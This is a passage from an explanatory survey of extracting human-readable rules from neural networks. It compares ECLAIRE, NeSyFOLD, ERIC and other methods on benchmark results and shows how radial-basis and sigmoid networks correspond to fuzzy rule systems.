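A new case gets the answer with the most votes among the final rules that apply to it, or a default answer if none applies. In the example above, a tree that finds four ways of satisfying all three conditions adds four rules instead of 64. The trees from step 4 use the inputs directly, whichever layer the rule came from, so the program never has to chain one layer's approximation onto another's and can process the layers in parallel.

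The running time follows from a few counts. A tree grown on N examples has at most N leaves, so each layer yields at most N rules, and each rule has at most N − 1 conditions. Checking all these rules on all N examples takes on the order of N³ steps. ECLAIRE also grows a tree for each rule. If growing one tree takes time proportional to N^p × m^q, where m is the largest number of units in any layer, then N trees take N^(p+1) × m^q. For a network with d hidden layers, the total is

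O(d × N^max(3, p+1) × m^q)

For C5.0, p = 2 and q = 1, so the bound is O(d × N³ × m). This is polynomial, but doubling the number of examples can multiply the time by eight.

ECLAIRE uses the hidden layers to find useful intermediate conditions, and its final rules approximate the network's outputs. These rules don't describe how one layer computes the next, which was part of the aim of staged extraction.

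### Results on six tasks

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D, a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0, and PedC5.0, a pedagogical method. PedC5.0 ignores the hidden layers and grows a C5.0 tree to predict the network's outputs from its inputs. All experiments used fivefold cross-validation and ran on a 2016 laptop with a limit of six hours each.

In the XOR task, each of 1,000 cases has ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" when exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1. Two medical tasks use about 1,000 gene-expression measurements per patient to predict a breast tumour's oestrogen-receptor status (ER) or its tissue type. MAGIC contains 19,020 simulated telescope signals, which the network sorts into gamma rays and background radiation. MiniBooNE has 130,065 particle-detector events, and Letters has 20,000 descriptions of printed capital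 letters. The networks had between two and five hidden layers.

| Task | Method | Fidelity (%) | Accuracy (%) | Rules | Time (s) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | REM-D | 88.2 | 88.4 | 3,337 | 116 | 758 |
| | ECLAIRE | 91.4 | 91.8 | 87 | 4 | 524 |
| | PedC5.0 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 308 |
| Tumour, ER | REM-D | 92.3 | 91.9 | 1,573 | 155 | 7,346 |
| | ECLAIRE | 94.7 | 94.1 | 48 | 61 | 9,519 |
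| | PedC5.0 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 22 | 21 | 1,661 |
| Tumour, tissue | REM-D | 89.4 | 89.4 | 71 | 129 | 11,711 |
| | ECLAIRE | 89.4 | 88.9 | 30 | 54 | 4,754 |
| | PedC5.0 | 89.3 | 87.9 | 13 | 17 | 311 |
| MAGIC | REM-D | 81.1 | 78.6 | 3,617 | 356 | 8,519 |
| | ECLAIRE | 87.4 | 84.6 | 396 | 58 | 1,278 |
| | PedC5.0 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 58 | 3 | 890 |
| MiniBooNE | REM-D | 87.3 | 85.2 | 1,183 | 2,981 | 19,958 |
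| | ECLAIRE | 94.6 | 91.4 | 1,485 | 2,931 | 3,556 |
| | PedC5.0 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 151 | 87 | 17,608 |
| Letters | REM-D | 4.0 | 4.2 | 13,144 | 1,577 | 37,918 |
| | ECLAIRE | 55.7 | 55.7 | 1,219 | 473 | 2,802 |
| | PedC5.0 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 468 | 5 | 1,510 |

ECLAIRE is clearly better than REM-D, matching or exceeding its fidelity on every task, usually with far fewer rules. DeepRED's fidelity was close to REM-D's throughout, and it usually produced even more rules. On the larger datasets, both older methods finished in time only when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made them stop splitting early, which left their rules too crude. On Letters, they did no better than guessing among 26 letters. The size of their rule sets also varied widely. On MAGIC, REM-D averaged 3,617 rules with a standard deviation of 6,748, while ECLAIRE averaged 396 with a standard deviation of 75.

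Decompositional extraction has less of an advantage over PedC5.0. Using the hidden layers makes a large difference only on XOR. A tree learner picks one test at a time, and no test on a single input helps predict the XOR answer, so PedC5.0 finds no useful first test. A hidden-layer rule probably corresponds to something simpler, such as "x1 is high and x2 is low", which a single test on x1 already helps predict. On the other binary tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity is only 0.1 to 2 percentage points higher, and it needs two to ten times as many rules to achieve this, while PedC5.0 does better on Letters.

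C5.0 was part of the problem on Letters. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced it with CART, another tree learner, fidelity rose to about 85% for both ECLAIRE and the pedagogical method, though ECLAIRE used 3,706 rules and the pedagogical method 1,094. A variant of ECLAIRE that also grows trees directly from the inputs in step 2 reached 88.8%, but with 4,800 rules, which few people would call readable.

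These figures are somewhat optimistic for every method, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried several settings of each and reported the one that did best on the test data. One of their MiniBooNE numbers must also be wrong. They report 97.9% accuracy for the network, 94.6% agreement between the network and ECLAIRE's rules, and 91.4% accuracy for the rules. If the first two figures were correct, the rules would be right on at least 92.5% of cases.

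In further experiments on MiniBooNE, using half the training examples halved both the time ECLAIRE took and the number of rules it produced, and lowered fidelity by less than half a point. Skipping some hidden layers or dropping the least reliable quarter of the intermediate rules also did little harm.

### Fewer rules on the telescope data

In August 2026, Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues reported much smaller rule sets for MAGIC in *Bern2Edge*. They want to run classifiers on cheap, low-power chips, and rule extraction is one of their two methods. They train a network that uses Bernstein polynomials as activation functions. These are smooth curves, and the network learns their shapes along with its weights. Each rule combines conditions of the form "this first-layer unit's weighted sum lies between these two values". The thresholds come from the peaks, valleys and bends of each curve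 and from an evenly spaced grid. A greedy search then selects rules that cover many examples with few conflicts.

| Method on MAGIC | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLAIRE | 396 | 3.82 | 84.6 | 87.4 |
| Bern2Edge, more coverage | 44 | 1.86 | 84.4 | 91.8 |
| Bern2Edge, fewer rules | 24 | 1.87 | 82.8 | 94.6 |

The table takes ECLAIRE's fidelity from the ECLAIRE paper. Gamal El-Din and colleagues report 89.4% instead, and their MAGIC figures for DeepRED and REM-D are also too high. All three figures match the results for the tumour-tissue task, so the team probably copied the wrong rows. The mistake makes their own method look less impressive than it should.

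The reduction from 396 rules to 44 is still smaller than it seems. A condition in ECLAIRE compares one input with a number, whereas a condition in Bern2Edge is oblique and, on MAGIC, sums as many as three weighted inputs. Cases that no rule covers go to a separate decision tree of depth 4, which can have up to 16 branches of its own. The networks also differ, because Gamal El-Din and colleagues did not rerun the older methods, and their fidelity figures measure agreement with a polynomial network that they trained for this purpose. Their results show that one can train a network for MAGIC that has a short description, but they don't provide a shorter description of the network that ECLAIRE explained.

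### Keeping the sizes of activations

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) avoids rounding activations. For each hidden unit, the algorithm stores a list of pairs, each with a rule about the inputs and a formula for the unit's output when that rule holds. This works because a ReLU unit outputs either 0 or its weighted sum, so it is a linear function within each region of the inputs, and the next layer can add up these formulas.

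Their example is a network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or not from colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Each possible value has its own 0-or-1 input, and exactly one colour and one size are 1. The hidden units are

n1 = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)
n2 = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

and the answer is "ripe" when n1 + n2 − 1 is at least 0. For a red tomato, both units simplify to "medium + big", which is 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. The final sum is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 or 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. For a yellow tomato both units are 0 and the sum is −1. The extracted rule is therefore "ripe if red and either medium or big", and it agrees with the network on all six possible tomatoes.

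Lal and Mithal claim that their rules always give the same prediction as the network, but the claim has limits. The algorithm accepts only categorical inputs, so numerical data must first be divided into intervals, and the rules are exact for a network that takes those intervals as its inputs. The algorithm also accepts sigmoid hidden units, but it treats them as approximately on or off, which reintroduces the rounding error. Extracting exact rules can also take a lot of computation. If a unit has p inputs from the previous layer and each has a list of n rules, there may be n^p combinations to check. The program speeds this up by always listing the features in the same order, so that two rules are compatible only when one is the beginning of the other, which lets it skip most of the incompatible pairs.

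### Training with extraction in mind

Rounding does less damage if the activations are already close to 0 or 1. Huynh, in *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, encourages this during training by adding a term to the error:

total error = α × (ordinary error) − β/2 × (sum of squared distances between the hidden activations of every pair of examples)

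Training minimizes the total, which pushes the activations of different examples apart. Sigmoid activations must stay between 0 and 1, so they collect near those two values, where a single threshold is often enough to separate them. The weight β has to be tiny because the sum runs over every pair of examples. If β is too large, training pushes all the activations to these extremes and the network classifies badly.

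Huynh extracted rules from networks with one hidden layer, trained with and without the extra term, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Data set | Rules without the term | Rules with the term | Rule accuracy without (%) | Rule accuracy with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 70 | 42 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| Yeast proteins | 91 | 75 | 51.9 | 52.0 |
| Nursery applications | 192 | 137 | 87.9 | 87.5 |
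| Splice junctions | 567 | 268 | 92.0 | 90.4 |

The reductions range from 18% to 53%, and only the splice-junction rules lose more than half a point of accuracy. Huynh also tried a fifth data set, image segmentation, which is missing from the table of results. Its accuracy fell as β rose, so the method evidently doesn't suit every problem, and 268 rules is still a lot to read.

In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz propose retraining an existing deep network, rather than starting again, to make its rules easier to extract. The rules then describe the retrained network, so a bank that has been using the original would need to switch to the retrained one for the explanation to be accurate.

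### Adding prior knowledge to a deep network

In staged extraction, the obvious place for a person to add knowledge is the final rule set. Zohreh Shams, Mateja Jamnik and colleagues designed REM-D as part of REM, a larger method for healthcare that combines the extracted rules with rules from other sources, including human knowledge. This is easy to do, but it corrects only the rules, not the network.

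Tran and d'Avila Garcez's *Deep Logic Networks* (2018) puts knowledge into the network itself, as KBANN does for shallower ones. They work with deep belief networks, which consist of several layers of on-or-off units that training builds up one layer at a time, at first without using the correct answers. Their rules carry a number that expresses confidence:

1.9 : h if and only if x1 AND NOT x2

To insert this rule, one sets the weight from x1 to h to 1.9 and the weight from x2 to h to −1.9, then trains the network on data. Extraction reverses the process by replacing a hidden unit's weights with one shared size and a sign for each. Suppose h has weights of 2.0, −1.8 and 0.3 on x1, x2 and x3 after training. Their average size is about 1.4. The weight of 0.3 is less than half of that, so the rule omits x3. The average size of the other two weights is 1.9, which becomes the rule's confidence.

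This takes little computation because it needs no search through combinations of inputs, and the confidence values preserve some of the information that true-or-false rules discard. The extracted rules reportedly lose accuracy in higher layers, probably because each layer's rules use the approximate results of the layer below as inputs, so errors accumulate. Inserting knowledge is also harder in those layers. An expert can write a rule about x1 and x2, which are named measurements, but a rule for a unit in the third layer has to refer to units in the second, which usually have no names.

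## Using image filters as named propositions

A rule about pixels is unreadable even when it is correct. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a network 150,528 input numbers, and a condition such as "input 31,207 is above 0.4" means nothing to a person. An object such as a bathtub also covers different pixels in every photograph. Methods such as DeepRED and ECLAIRE, whose final rules are about the inputs, are therefore of little use for images. Two image systems, ERIC and NeSyFOLD, instead write rules about the units of a late layer and name those units once the network is trained.

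Both work on convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the patch beneath it. These sums form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Later filters take earlier feature maps as input, so they can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) relies on a finding by Zhou and colleagues that CNNs trained to recognise scenes develop object detectors in their last convolutional layer. If filter 52 responds to bathtubs, a person can understand the proposition "filter 52 is on".

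### From a feature map to true or false

Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi published ERIC (Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions) in 2021. ERIC and NeSyFOLD follow the same steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the feature map of every filter in the last convolutional layer.
2. Reduce each feature map to one number, its norm.
3. Count the filter as on if the norm is above that filter's threshold, and as off otherwise.
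4. Learn rules that predict the class from these true-or-false variables.
5. Give a human label to each filter that appears in the rules.

The systems differ in the details. In the version that Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) describe in *From explanation to intervention*, ERIC adds up the absolute values in the map, while NeSyFOLD takes the square root of the sum of their squares. A map with the values 3, 0, 0 and 4 has a norm of 7 by the first method and 5 by the second. ERIC's threshold is the filter's average norm over the training images. NeSyFOLD uses

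threshold = 0.6 × average norm + 0.7 × standard deviation

Suppose a filter's norms on five images are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so NeSyFOLD's threshold is 3.39 and the filter is on for three images. With the average as the threshold, it is on for only two.

The norm discards the position of the response. A rule can therefore refer to a bathtub and a towel, but not to a towel hanging above a bathtub.

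### Rules with exceptions

For step 4, ERIC grows a decision tree similar to C4.5's. NeSyFOLD uses FOLD-SE-M, a program by Wang and Gupta that learns rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly, unless they are penguins". For each class, FOLD-SE-M builds a rule by adding conditions that keep images of that class and exclude the others. If the rule still covers some images from other classes, the program swaps the two groups and calls itself to find a rule for those images, and this second rule becomes the exception. One setting limits the ratio of wrong to right images that the main part of a rule may cover, and another sets the minimum number of images a rule must cover.

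Padalkar and colleagues give this example:

`target(X,'2') :- not 3(X), 54(X), not ab1(X).`

The sign `:-` means "if", the commas mean "and", and 3 and 54 are filter numbers. With labels, the rule becomes

`target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).`

Image X shows a bathroom if the bed filter is off, the bathtub filter is on and the exception ab1 does not apply. A separate rule defines ab1. For instance, `ab1(X) :- price_tag(X)` would exclude a bathroom showroom from the class. The interpreter checks the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first that applies, so it uses a lower rule only if every rule above it fails.

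In NeSyFOLD, the rules replace all the layers after the last convolutional layer. The convolutional layers still compute the feature maps, and the rules do not describe how.

### Naming the filters

Naming is easiest when a network has one unit for each concept. In *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), a CNN reads a three-by-three board on which handwritten digits stand for X, O and blank. The researchers checked which kind of digit each of three output units responded to, named the units X, O and B, and used these names in the learned formulas.

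A photograph contains many more concepts, and the usual way to label a filter is to look at the images that activate it most strongly and judge what they have in common. NeSyFOLD automates this with segmentation masks, in which people have marked which object each pixel belongs to. The program takes the ten images with the highest norms for the filter and keeps only the areas where the filter responds. It measures how much of each area every object fills, adds up these scores over the images and rescales them. The label includes every concept that scores within a set margin of the best one, so with a margin of 0.1, a filter that scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers is labelled "cabinets1 door1". The number after each concept distinguishes this filter from others labelled with the same concepts.

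The masks are prior knowledge, since the network trains only on whole images and their classes. They affect the names but not the network or the logic of the rules. Padalkar and colleagues also suggest that if filters for sand and water already exist, a person could write a rule for a class the network has never seen, such as `target(X,'beach') :- sand(X), water(X)`, but they leave this for future work.

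To test the labels, the team inspected test images that the rules had classified correctly and checked whether the filters that were on had responded to at least one visible concept in their labels. Wider margins necessarily gave better results, because they produce longer labels with more concepts that could match. The test covered only conditions that were true, so it provides no evidence that `not bed(X)` means there is no bed in the picture.

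### Accuracy, fidelity and size

Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyFOLD on photographs of rooms, roads and German traffic signs, using VGG16, a 16-layer CNN. They also retrained each network with Elite BackProp, which rewards a few strongly responding filters for each class and penalises the rest. The table gives averages over five runs on five of the seven tasks. Size is the total number of conditions in the rules.

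| Task | CNN accuracy (%) | Method | Fidelity (%) | Accuracy (%) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97 | ERIC | 89 | 89 | 52 |
| | | NeSyFOLD | 93 | 92 | 28 |
| | | NeSyFOLD, sparse | 93 | 92 | 12 |
| 3 rooms | 94 | ERIC | 82 | 81 | 118 |
| | | NeSyFOLD | 85 | 84 | 49 |
| | | NeSyFOLD, sparse | 87 | 86 | 16 |
| 5 rooms | 85 | ERIC | 65 | 63 | 171 |
| | | NeSyFOLD | 67 | 64 | 131 |
| | | NeSyFOLD, sparse | 70 | 67 | 30 |
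| 10 rooms | 70 | ERIC | 39 | 36 | 208 |
| | | NeSyFOLD | 46 | 42 | 131 |
| | | NeSyFOLD, sparse | 49 | 44 | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98 | ERIC | 73 | 73 | 626 |
| | | NeSyFOLD | 75 | 75 | 418 |
| | | NeSyFOLD, sparse | 85 | 85 | 99 |

NeSyFOLD's rules are shorter than ERIC's on every task and usually a little more faithful. The published average fidelities, 78% for NeSyFOLD and 70% for ERIC, exaggerate the difference because ERIC has no fidelity figures for the two road tasks, where NeSyFOLD did well. On the five tasks with fidelity figures for both, the averages are 73% and 70%. ERIC's figures come from earlier papers because its code is proprietary.

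Both systems do much worse when there are many classes. With ten classes of room, NeSyFOLD's rules disagree with the network more often than they agree, although the team learned them only from the images that the network classified most confidently. On traffic signs, accuracy falls from 98% to 75%. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the thresholds, since more classes require more filters, each with its own threshold.

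Sparse training shortens the rules by half or more and usually improves fidelity, but the rules then describe the retrained network rather than the original. A later method by the same group pushes the filters towards on-or-off values during training (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*). Its rule sets are reportedly 53% smaller on average than those from earlier methods, with accuracy within 3% of the CNN's.

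### Editing the rules for chest X-rays

Ngan and colleagues let a medical professional change the extracted rules. They also used Elite BackProp, training a VGG16 network to distinguish healthy chests from those with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They used 400 X-rays for training and 80 for validation, and half of each set showed healthy chests.

To name the filters, they trained a second network to find nine anatomical regions. A filter received a region's name if its response overlapped that region enough in more than 70% of the images. Filters that matched more than two regions, or none, remained "uninterpretable".

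ERIC's first tree used five filters. One was on the upper mediastinum (the middle of the chest above the heart), one on the outline of the heart, two on the right collarbone, and one was uninterpretable. The medical reviewer found no meaningful connection between the last three and effusion. The team replaced them with filters on the left and right hilum, where airways and blood vessels enter the lungs. The new tree includes these rules:

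- IF the upper mediastinum is clear AND the heart's outline is not obscured THEN healthy
- IF the upper mediastinum is unclear AND the left hilum is unclear THEN effusion
- IF the upper mediastinum is unclear AND the left hilum is clear AND the right hilum is unclear THEN effusion
- IF the upper mediastinum is unclear AND both hila are clear THEN healthy

| | Effusions recognised (%) | Healthy chests recognised (%) | Fidelity (%) |
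|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 95.0 | 97.5 | – |
| First rules | 93.0 | 96.0 | 98.2 |
| Edited rules | 93.0 | 96.5 | 97.0 |

These percentages fit groups of 200 images but not groups of 40, so the team almost certainly measured them on the training images. Results on new patients could be worse.

The edit reduced fidelity very little, so two trees with different reasons describe the network almost equally well. A doctor's preference for one tree does not make it the better account of what the network does. Ngan and colleagues mention that the collarbone filters may reveal how the patient was positioned. If the network uses this clue, removing it from the rules hides a fault that a hospital would want to know about.

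They also switched off groups of filters in the network itself, which had an accuracy of 96.2% with all of them active. Accuracy was 94.3% with only the filters that had anatomical names, 19% of the total, and 93.0% with only the other 81%. The unnamed filters therefore held enough information for a good diagnosis. But a tree built from filters that hardly matched any region did little better than guessing, recognising 48.5% of effusions and 64.0% of healthy chests. One likely reason is that the information is spread over too many filters for a short rule to capture.

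### Rules that slide across the image

Extraction can also continue down to the pixels if the rules move across the image as filters do. Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021), in *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, do this for networks whose hidden units have only two possible outputs, so extraction needs no further rounding. They number the nine pixels under a three-by-three filter from x1 to x9. A rule for the filter might be

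(x6 AND NOT x8) OR x9

Here x6 is the pixel to the right of the filter's centre, wherever the filter is. The length of the rule therefore depends on the size of the filter, not the size of the image. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small area, becomes an "or" when all values are 0 or 1.

The program finds a rule for each filter by trial and error. It starts with a random formula of up to 40 alternatives and repeatedly picks an example that the formula gets wrong. If the formula should be true for that example, the program removes conditions from one alternative. If it should be false, the program adds a condition to an alternative that wrongly applies. The rules for one layer then supply the inputs for the next.

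Burkhardt and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10), after converting the images to patterns of black and white dots. Each task was to separate one class from the rest. On all three datasets, the layered rules agreed with the network more often than rules learned only from its inputs and outputs, with the largest advantage on CIFAR10. The layered rules were less accurate than the network on every dataset. They were about as accurate as the input-output rules, except on CIFAR10, where they were slightly more accurate.

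The rules are less strong on readability. Burkhardt and colleagues draw each alternative as a small picture, with white for "must be true", black for "must be false" and grey for "doesn't matter". When there are many alternatives, they add the pictures together, which produces something like a blurred digit or shoe. For these pictures they used a filter as large as the whole image, because smaller filters gave nothing interpretable on MNIST. They acknowledge that formulas for real images are too large for people to inspect, and they think it is more promising to have a program verify them.

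### One filter, several concepts

One filter may respond to several things, and one concept may be spread over many filters, so El Mekkaoui and colleagues' objection to reading rules off single units applies to filters too. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that networks have more features to represent than they have units, so they store features as overlapping patterns. If filter 52 responds to both bathtubs and white cars, `bathtub(X)` is a misleading name, and a rule that uses it may fail for reasons its reader can't see. If detecting a bathtub takes twelve filters, no single condition corresponds to a bathtub.

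Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested a related claim, that hidden units are too complicated for short rules. For each unit, they looked for an M-of-N rule about the units in the layer before. They chose a threshold for every unit, sorted a unit's inputs by the size of their weights, and tried "at least M of the first N" for every M and N. Each rule received the score

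score = error + β × complexity

and the lowest score won. The error is the share of cases in which the rule is wrong about the unit. Complexity is the logarithm of the number of conditions in the written-out rule, divided by the largest value possible for that many inputs. A high β favours short rules.

One filter in the first layer of a Fashion-MNIST network has 25 inputs. Three settings of β gave three rules:

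| Rule | Conditions when written out | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 0.025 |
| At least 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.043 |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |

The errors are almost certainly fractions, so 0.025 means 2.5%. Odense and d'Avila Garcez print a percent sign after them, but they also print one after the final layer's 0.013, which their results table implies is 1.3%.

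The main experiment compared three MNIST networks, each with two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and an output layer. To keep errors from accumulating, each layer's rules received the network's real activations. In the first two networks, which differed only in their activation function, the layer of 128 units was the hardest to describe. Many of its inputs mattered too little individually to appear in a rule, but together they affected the result. The network with hyperbolic tangent units allowed simpler rules in its hidden layers than the one with ReLU units, at about the same minimum error.

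The output layer was much easier to describe. With a mild penalty on complexity, its rules were right in 98.7% of cases on MNIST, 98.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 99.9% on a set of faces, often using only a few of the available units. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a rule for one digit out of ten would be right about 90% of the time if it always answered "no". The exception was the third MNIST network, whose first three layers were trained as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input without class labels. Its hidden layers were generally easier to describe, but no rule of any length described its output layer accurately, although the paper's abstract suggests otherwise.

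This supports extracting rules near the output, as ERIC and NeSyFOLD do, but it doesn't support the names given to filters, because a rule about units 17 and 90 can be short and accurate even if neither unit has a clear meaning. The rules can also differ from the network on unusual inputs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 images so that the MNIST network misclassified them all, and the rules classified 376 correctly. That is promising for robustness, but it means the rules disagreed with the network on at least those 376 images.

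### Changing the network to suit the names

Some replies to the objection leave the network unchanged. NeSyFOLD's labels can list several concepts, which is more accurate but makes the rules vaguer. A variant, NeSyFOLD-G, handles concepts spread over several filters. It first groups filters with similar feature maps, so that a rule's condition can refer to a group (*Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability*, 2024).

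Other replies change the network, as Elite BackProp does. Vision transformers need this even more than CNNs. They cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, so they have no filters that could serve as object detectors. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replace the transformer's final classification layer with a "sparse concept layer", whose sigmoid units take their input from the vector that summarises the image. Training minimises

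total loss = α × contrastive loss + β × entropy + γ × average activation

The contrastive loss makes activations similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. The entropy term penalises activations near 0.5. Entropy is 0.69 for an activation of 0.5, 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.06 for 0.99. The last term keeps most units off. After training, the program rounds each activation to 0 or 1 using a threshold of 0.5, passes the results to FOLD-SE-M and labels the units with NeSyFOLD's algorithm.

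Padalkar and Gupta report better average accuracy than a standard vision transformer, whereas earlier systems of this kind usually lost accuracy. But their rules belong to a new classifier and don't explain the standard transformer. The contrastive loss also encourages units to stand for whole classes. In the extreme case, a unit that is on for every bathroom and nothing else gives the rule "it is a bathroom if the bathroom unit is on", which is accurate but explains nothing. Labelling that unit "bathtub" would make the rule look more informative than it is.

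Concept-based networks avoid this by naming the concepts before training. People annotate the training images with concepts, and the network learns to predict these concepts and use them to classify images. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *ASCENT-ViT*, add a concept-prediction component to vision transformers and align its internal representations with the annotations. They report improved predictions and accurate concept explanations on five datasets. As in KBANN, the units have meanings before training begins, but a concept gets its own unit only if someone has annotated it.

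## Networks that compute the same function as fuzzy rules

A fuzzy rule's conditions can be partly true, so fuzzy rules can preserve the sizes of activations, which true-or-false propositions discard. In the 1990s and 2000s, several researchers proved that certain networks compute exactly the same function as certain sets of fuzzy rules, so there is no need to estimate the rules' fidelity from test cases.

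### How fuzzy rules produce a number

Most of the rules below belong to TSK systems, which take their name from Takagi, Sugeno and Kang. A TSK rule has fuzzy conditions, but its conclusion is a number or a linear function of the inputs. Suppose a bank sets credit limits, in thousands, with two rules:

- IF income is high AND debt is low THEN limit = 9
- IF income is low AND debt is high THEN limit = 1

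The membership functions give one applicant's income a degree of 0.7 for "high" and 0.3 for "low". Their debt is low to degree 0.6 and high to degree 0.4. "And" usually means multiplication in these systems, so the first rule has a strength of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the second a strength of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The system then averages the conclusions, weighting each by the strength of its rule:

limit = (0.42 × 9 + 0.12 × 1) / (0.42 + 0.12) = 7.2

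Some systems leave out the division and use the weighted sum, which is 3.9 here.

A common membership function is the Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve with centre c and width σ:

membership of x = exp(−(x − c)² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 at the centre and approaches 0 on both sides without ever reaching it.

### Radial-basis networks

Each hidden unit in a radial-basis network has a centre, a point in the input space. Its activation depends only on how far the input is from that point, not on a weighted sum of the inputs. With a Gaussian, the activation is exp(−distance² / 2σ²). Each unit also has a constant, and the network's output is the average of these constants, weighted by the activations.

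This already looks like fuzzy inference, and in 1993 Jang and Sun proved that the two can be identical. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks*, list the conditions:

1. The network has as many hidden units as the fuzzy system has rules.
2. The conclusion of every rule is a constant.
3. The membership functions within a rule are Gaussians of the same width.
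4. The strength of a rule is the product of its memberships.
5. Both systems combine their results in the same way, either by weighted average or by weighted sum.

The proof works because a squared distance is a sum of squares, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. For a unit with centre (1, 2) and width 1, the input (1.5, 2.5) gives a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and an activation of exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78. The matching rule is "IF x1 is about 1 AND x2 is about 2". Each condition holds to degree exp(−0.125) ≈ 0.88, and the product of the two degrees is also exp(−0.25).

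Wu and colleagues suggest that condition 3 could allow other bell-shaped curves, provided the network and the fuzzy system use the same one. With more than one input, using the same curve is not always enough. For the curve 1 / (1 + distance²), an input that differs from the centre by 1 in each of two dimensions gives an activation of 1/3, whereas the two memberships are ½ each and multiply to ¼. The Gaussian avoids this mismatch because a Gaussian of the distance equals the product of one Gaussian per input. With another curve, the network's units would have to multiply one function per input to match the fuzzy system, and they would then no longer depend on distance alone.

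Hunt and colleagues relaxed the conditions differently, by generalising the network. Its units can have a different width for each input, ignore some inputs, and pass on a linear or nonlinear function instead of a constant. This covers the TSK systems people usually build. Wu and colleagues extended the comparison to mixtures of experts, in which a gating network sets the weight given to each of several smaller models. If the gate uses the Gaussian exponents above, these weights equal the normalised rule strengths, and each expert is the conclusion of one rule.

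They also warn against inferring equivalence from the fact that networks and fuzzy systems are both universal approximators. Either can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given enough parts, but that doesn't make a given network equal to a rule set of manageable size. Functional equivalence means that the two compute exactly the same function, with a relatively small number of parameters on both sides.

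### One rule for each sigmoid unit

Most networks do use weighted sums, so Jang and Sun's result doesn't apply to them. Benítez, Castro and Requena took on this case in *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black-Boxes* (1997), for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and an output that simply adds up its inputs. Part of the translation is only a change of notation. One can call the sigmoid curve a membership function A and write, for a hidden unit with output weight v:

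IF w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is A THEN y = v

The strength of this rule is the unit's activation, and the weighted sum of all the rules is the network's output. There is one rule per hidden unit. The condition still concerns a weighted sum, though, and a reader would prefer separate conditions on x1 and x2. To split it, Benítez, Castro and Requena introduced a new connective, the "interactive or":

a ∗ b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

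The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds. The odds of a degree a are a / (1 − a), and dividing a ∗ b by 1 minus itself gives

ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b))

which is the odds of a times the odds of b. The sigmoid of z has odds of e^z. Multiplying odds therefore adds the exponents, and the interactive or of two sigmoids is the sigmoid of their sum.

Suppose w1·x1 is 1 and w2·x2 is 0.5, with no bias. The two sigmoids are 0.731 and 0.622, with odds of 2.72 and 1.65. The odds multiply to 4.48, which corresponds to a degree of 4.48 / 5.48, so 0.731 ∗ 0.622 ≈ 0.818. The sigmoid of the sum, 1.5, is also 0.818. A bias can enter as one more factor that doesn't depend on the inputs.

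The interactive or combines two degrees above 0.5 into a higher degree than either, and two below 0.5 into a lower one. Combining a degree with 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and 0.9 ∗ 0.1 is exactly 0.5. The connective therefore differs from both a fuzzy "and", which never exceeds its weaker condition, and a fuzzy "or", which never falls below its stronger one.

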